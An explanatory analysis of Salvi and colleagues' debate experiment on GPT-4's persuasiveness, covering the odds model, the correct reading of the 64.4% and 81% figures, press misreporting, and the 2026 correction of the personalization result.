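Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") just before the debate and again just after it. If someone's rating rises from 2 to 3, an opponent arguing PRO has gained ground and an opponent arguing CON has lost it, so averaging the raw changes would mix successes with failures. Salvi and colleagues therefore converted each rating $A$ into an aligned agreement score, $\tilde{A}$, in which a higher number always means closer to the opponent's side:

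$$\tilde{A} = \begin{cases} 6 - A & \text{if the participant argued PRO} \\ A & \text{if the participant argued CON} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a PRO participant's agreement falls from 4 to 3. Their opponent is arguing CON, so the participant has moved towards the opponent, and the aligned score rises from 6 − 4 = 2 to 6 − 3 = 3. CON participants' ratings need no conversion, because their opponents argue PRO and a rise in agreement is already a move towards the opponent.

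The conversion treats disagreement with a proposition as equally strong agreement with its opposite. People who tend to agree with any statement would violate this assumption, but the software assigned sides at random, so the resulting errors should be similar in every condition. A misprint in the original article defined persuasion by comparing the score after the debate with itself. The 2026 correction changed the definition to compare the scores before and after the debate.

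### A model for a five-step scale

Salvi and colleagues used a partial proportional odds model, which relies only on the order of the answers. The simplest analysis, averaging the changes in score, would count a move from 3 to 4 as equal to a move from 4 to 5, although people may find it much easier to go from neutral to mild agreement than from mild to strong.

A five-point scale has four dividing lines, since a participant can end above 1, above 2, above 3 or above 4. For each line $a$, the model estimates the odds of ending above it. In simplified notation:

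$$\log \frac{P(\tilde{A}^{\text{post}} > a)}{P(\tilde{A}^{\text{post}} \le a)} = c_a + d_a(\tilde{A}^{\text{pre}}) + \beta$$

Here $c_a$ reflects how hard the line is to cross, and $d_a$ adjusts for the participant's score before the debate, so the model in effect compares people who started from the same score. The effect of the condition is $\beta$, which is zero for the Human–Human baseline, and the odds ratio is $e^{\beta}$.

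The model is "proportional" because a single $\beta$ applies at all four lines, and "partial" because the starting score can matter more at some lines than at others. According to the coefficients in Salvi and colleagues' preprint, starting at 2 rather than 1 multiplies the odds of ending above 1 by about 6.5 but has no clear effect on the odds of ending above 4. A formal test rejected a constant effect for the starting score but not for any of the three conditions, though the result for personalized human opponents was close to significant (P = 0.06).

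The researchers clustered the standard errors by debate because the results of two people in the same debate can be related. The confidence intervals therefore treat debates, not people, as independent.

### Effects against the human baseline

| Opponent | Change in odds against the baseline | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |
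| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only personalized GPT-4 clearly beat the baseline. The article describes GPT-4 without personal data as "on par" with human opponents, which is too strong because the interval includes both a sizeable advantage and a modest disadvantage. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies and also found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between language models and people, though results varied widely across settings.

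To turn the main result into a probability, suppose that 30% of participants in the baseline end above some point on the scale, which is odds of about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.812 gives 0.78, or a probability of about 44%. This is an increase of 14 percentage points, a little under half of the original 30%.

The 30% is invented, but the preprint's coefficients give a rough idea of the real percentages for a participant with an average starting position:

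| Ends the debate with an aligned score | Human–Human baseline | Personalized GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 85% | 91% |
| Above 2 | 61% | 74% |
| Above 3 (on the opponent's side) | 25% | 38% |
| Above 4 (strongly on the opponent's side) | 8% | 14% |

By this estimate, about 13 more people in every 100 end up on their opponent's side of neutral after debating personalized GPT-4 than after debating a human. That is a substantial difference for a ten-minute written debate, though most people still don't end up agreeing with GPT-4.

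### "64.4% of the time"

The article's abstract also gives the main result as a percentage of wins: when GPT-4 with personal data and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This is the same odds ratio in another form. Take two participants who started from the same score, one who debated personalized GPT-4 and one from the baseline, and choose a dividing line on the scale. Let $p$ be the first person's chance of ending above it and $q$ the second person's. If exactly one of them ends above the line, the chance that it is the person who faced GPT-4 is

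$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)} = \frac{1.812}{1.812 + 1} \approx 0.644$$

The middle step works because $p(1-q)$ divided by $q(1-p)$ is the odds ratio. The confidence interval converts the same way, to a range of about 56% to 72%.

The calculation leaves out ties, which are common. With the invented figures of 44% and 30%, only the participant who debated GPT-4 would end above the line in about 31 of every 100 pairs, and only the participant who debated a human would in about 17. In the other 52, both or neither would end above it. The 64.4% isn't a share of debates won, because nobody in the experiment debated both kinds of opponent and no judge declared a winner.

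Many readers saw the results misreported. Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* reported that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive" than human opponents, but 64.4% was the share of untied comparisons that GPT-4 won, not the increase in its persuasiveness. Ticong (2025), in *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’*, reported a win rate of 64% without mentioning ties and described the AI as "81% more likely" to shift opinions. The 81% was an increase in odds, which would raise a 30% chance to 44%, not 54%.

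### Movement towards one's own side

The odds ratios compare opponents and don't show which way people moved. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues reported an average change in the aligned score of −0.22 in the baseline, so people who debated another person moved, on average, towards the side they had been told to defend. Debates with personalized GPT-4 were the only kind with a positive average, at +0.14. The 0.36 gap between these two averages matches the result of a simpler linear regression in the article (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.60).

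More than half of this gap comes from the baseline moving in the wrong direction. Given the spread of individual changes and a sample of 150, the 95% interval for the +0.14 also runs from about −0.05 to +0.33, so the true average could be zero. The experiment provides good evidence that people ended up closer to personalized GPT-4's position than to a human opponent's, but not that personalized GPT-4 moved people toward its side on average.

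The researchers call the negative shifts a backfire effect and suspect that self-persuasion is partly responsible. These are different explanations, because a backfire means the opponent's arguments push people away, whereas with self-persuasion those arguments may work, but less well than the participant's own.

The data can't separate the effect of arguing for a side from the effect of the opponent, as two invented cases show. If arguing for a side shifts people by −0.5 on its own, human opponents pulled them back by 0.28 and personalized GPT-4 by 0.64, making GPT-4 about twice as persuasive. If it shifts them by only −0.1, human opponents were counterproductive, pushing them a further 0.12 away, while personalized GPT-4 pulled them 0.24 closer. GPT-4's lead is 0.36 in both cases.

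The experiment had no group that wrote arguments without facing an opponent, so it couldn't measure self-persuasion directly. It also had no group that didn't debate at all, so it couldn't show how much ratings drift when people answer the same question twice. Hackenburg and colleagues did have a control group with no persuasive conversation, so they could report that conversations with AI moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Their participants also didn't have to defend an assigned side.

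Salvi and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the debate and did not follow up later, so some of the change may have been a brief reaction to a good closing argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, remained after a month. Those conversations were longer and less formal, so the same fraction may not apply to the debates. GPT-4's lead over human opponents could also have shrunk or grown if their effects faded at different rates.

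### High-strength topics

When Salvi and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group of topics, the advantage of personalized GPT-4 was no longer significant for high-strength propositions (+64.2%, 95% confidence interval −14.7% to +216.1%, P = 0.14). Gizmodo took this to mean that GPT-4 would do no better than its readers at a Thanksgiving argument.

The +64.2% estimate is only moderately lower than the overall +81.2%. The larger difference is in precision, because each group contains a third of the data. With the full sample's narrower margin of error, the same estimate would have been clearly significant. The preregistered 3 × 3 analysis found a strong and significant effect in every topic group. This finding and the unreliable grouping of topics leave little reason to think that GPT-4's advantage depended on topic strength.

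The article's discussion overstates the evidence when it says that GPT-4 outperformed people "across every topic and demographic". Each proposition had only five debates with each kind of opponent, far too few to establish an advantage on any single proposition.

### The 2026 correction

In both the preprint and the original article, the researchers reported a significant difference between the two GPT-4 conditions (P = 0.04) and wrote that personalized GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without personal data. On 3 September 2026, Salvi and colleagues announced that a calculation error had produced this P value. With the correct reference category, the odds of greater agreement were 48.7% higher with personalized GPT-4 than with the non-personalized version (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07).

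Readers can check the estimate from the original results by dividing the two odds ratios against the baseline:

$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.487$$

Readers could therefore work out the size of the difference from the article, but not its margin of error. That margin depends on the variation within both GPT-4 conditions, which the comparisons with the baseline don't provide separately.

Only a direct test of the gap between personalized and plain GPT-4 can show whether personal data made a difference, because two estimates can fall on either side of the significance threshold even when the gap between them is small or due to chance. Personalized GPT-4 significantly beat the baseline and plain GPT-4 did not, but their intervals against the baseline overlap from +26.0% to +77.3%. Both results are compatible with a true advantage of 50%, for example, in which case personal data would have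 made no difference.

The correction doesn't show that personalization failed, either. The interval includes both no effect and a doubling of the odds. The researchers attribute the result to limited statistical power, meaning the sample was too small to detect a real difference reliably, but there may also be no real difference. If the true effect were +48.7%, a new experiment would need roughly 350 people in each GPT-4 condition, instead of 150, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

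The correction changed the wording more than the evidence. A P value of 0.04 was already weak support for "strongly outperforms". The corrected text advises caution in attributing GPT-4's advantage over humans to personalization alone, rather than to the model's general persuasiveness. A later sentence in the discussion, which is not on the list of changes, still describes personalized GPT-4 as "significantly more effective" than the plain version.

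Salvi and colleagues also kept their claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did, but their correction includes no test of it. Access to the information multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.487 and human opponents' odds by 0.843. The ratio of these factors is 1.76, and a rough calculation from the published intervals puts P at about 0.05. The evidence for the claim is therefore borderline, and nearly a third of the gap comes from human opponents doing worse with the information, a decline that may itself be due to chance.

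### Does personal data help at all?

Before the correction, Salvi publicly gave personalization much of the credit. In *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*, Dolan (2025) quotes him calling the 64% figure "a landslide". Salvi also told Dolan that most people don't know how to tailor arguments on the fly, whereas the AI did so "almost effortlessly". He cited a debate on basic income in which GPT-4 varied its case with the participant's political party. The corrected comparison leaves open whether such tailoring persuaded more people.

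Hackenburg and colleagues had a large enough sample to detect even a small benefit from personalization, and they found one. The average gain across three methods was 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation. No method added more than 1 point in any of their studies. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

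Their models also had better information about participants than GPT-4 had. The simplest method gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and the other two added nine items, such as age, party and political knowledge. A person's own reasons are probably more useful in an argument than details such as employment status, which GPT-4 received.

The estimate from the debates is much larger. On average, participants moved 0.14 of a step towards personalized GPT-4 and slightly away from plain GPT-4, a gap of at least 3.5 points when the five-step scale is converted to a 100-point scale. Chance could have inflated this estimate, because estimates from small samples are often far from the true value. The prompts could also have contributed, because only personalized GPT-4 was instructed to persuade. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), the large studies found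 little benefit from microtargeting over strong generic prompts, but plain GPT-4 did not have such a prompt.

Personal data may matter more in short exchanges such as these debates, however. GPT-4 had to write its opening before it had read anything from the participant, so it had only the six facts to go on. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied averaged seven turns, so a model without a profile could learn a good deal from what people wrote.

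The kind of personalization probably matters too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict because researchers personalize in different ways, from using demographic facts to using people's initial preferences. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A debater who guesses badly from a profile could therefore be less persuasive than one who ignores it. This might explain why human opponents with personal data did slightly worse than the baseline, if that difference was real.
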